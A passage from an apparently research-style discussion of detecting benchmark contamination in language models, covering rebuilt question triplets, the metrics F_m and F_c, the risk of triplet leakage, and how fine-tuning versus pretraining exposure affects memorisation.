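| F_m distinguishes known from unknown items but not seen from unseen ones | Counts against F_m, since it is measuring knowledge |
| Rewording the question and reordering the options works as well as a triplet | Makes the extra cost of extraction hard to justify |

The experiment would also help to explain why Xu and colleagues found lower accuracy on memorised questions. If memorisation causes the difference, training a model on the questions should lower its F_c on their rebuilt versions. If F_c stays the same or rises, the lower accuracy probably has another cause, such as the questions' subject matter.

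### When the triplets leak

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilt questions can leak too, and ask developers not to train on them. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on the original items because it has memorised some of them, and 65 per cent on the rebuilt ones. If its developer then trains it on the published triplets with the options and answers, the second score might also rise to 80 per cent. The drop would disappear, and the model would look less contaminated even though it had trained on more of the test material.

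Extracting the triplets again would not help much, because a new extraction would often produce the same phrases from the question. Keeping the triplets private and publishing only the prompts and a small sample would be safer. Outside researchers could then check the procedure, but not the exact items behind a score.

### Fine-tuning and pretraining

Most of these experiments train a model on the benchmark questions after pretraining, so the questions are among the last things it learns. Questions leaked on the web usually enter training much earlier, mixed with far more text. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the same inserted texts less strongly than models trained on 100 billion. The final model did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it remembered them especially well if they appeared only in the last quarter.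 *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that later training can completely erase the effect of contamination, and that forgetting works differently when a model trains on a stream of new data than when it repeats a limited set.

Fine-tuning is therefore a hard test for the rebuilt items and an easy one for F_m. If rebuilding removes the advantage gained from intensive, recent exposure, it will probably also remove a weaker advantage from pretraining. Even if F_m detects questions from the last few hours of training, it may miss questions that appeared only a few times among trillions of pretraining tokens, as the data contamination quiz did.

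Training new models from scratch would be expensive, but Wei and colleagues have published theirs, along with a list of the inserted questions and how often each one appeared. Researchers could run TrinEval on these models using the MMLU questions in that list. The main obstacle is that models of this size, trained on relatively little text, may know too few of the answers to show whether F_c measures capability. Researchers could still test whether F_m rises with the number of appearances and how much of the advantage on repeated questions remains after the questions are rebuilt.
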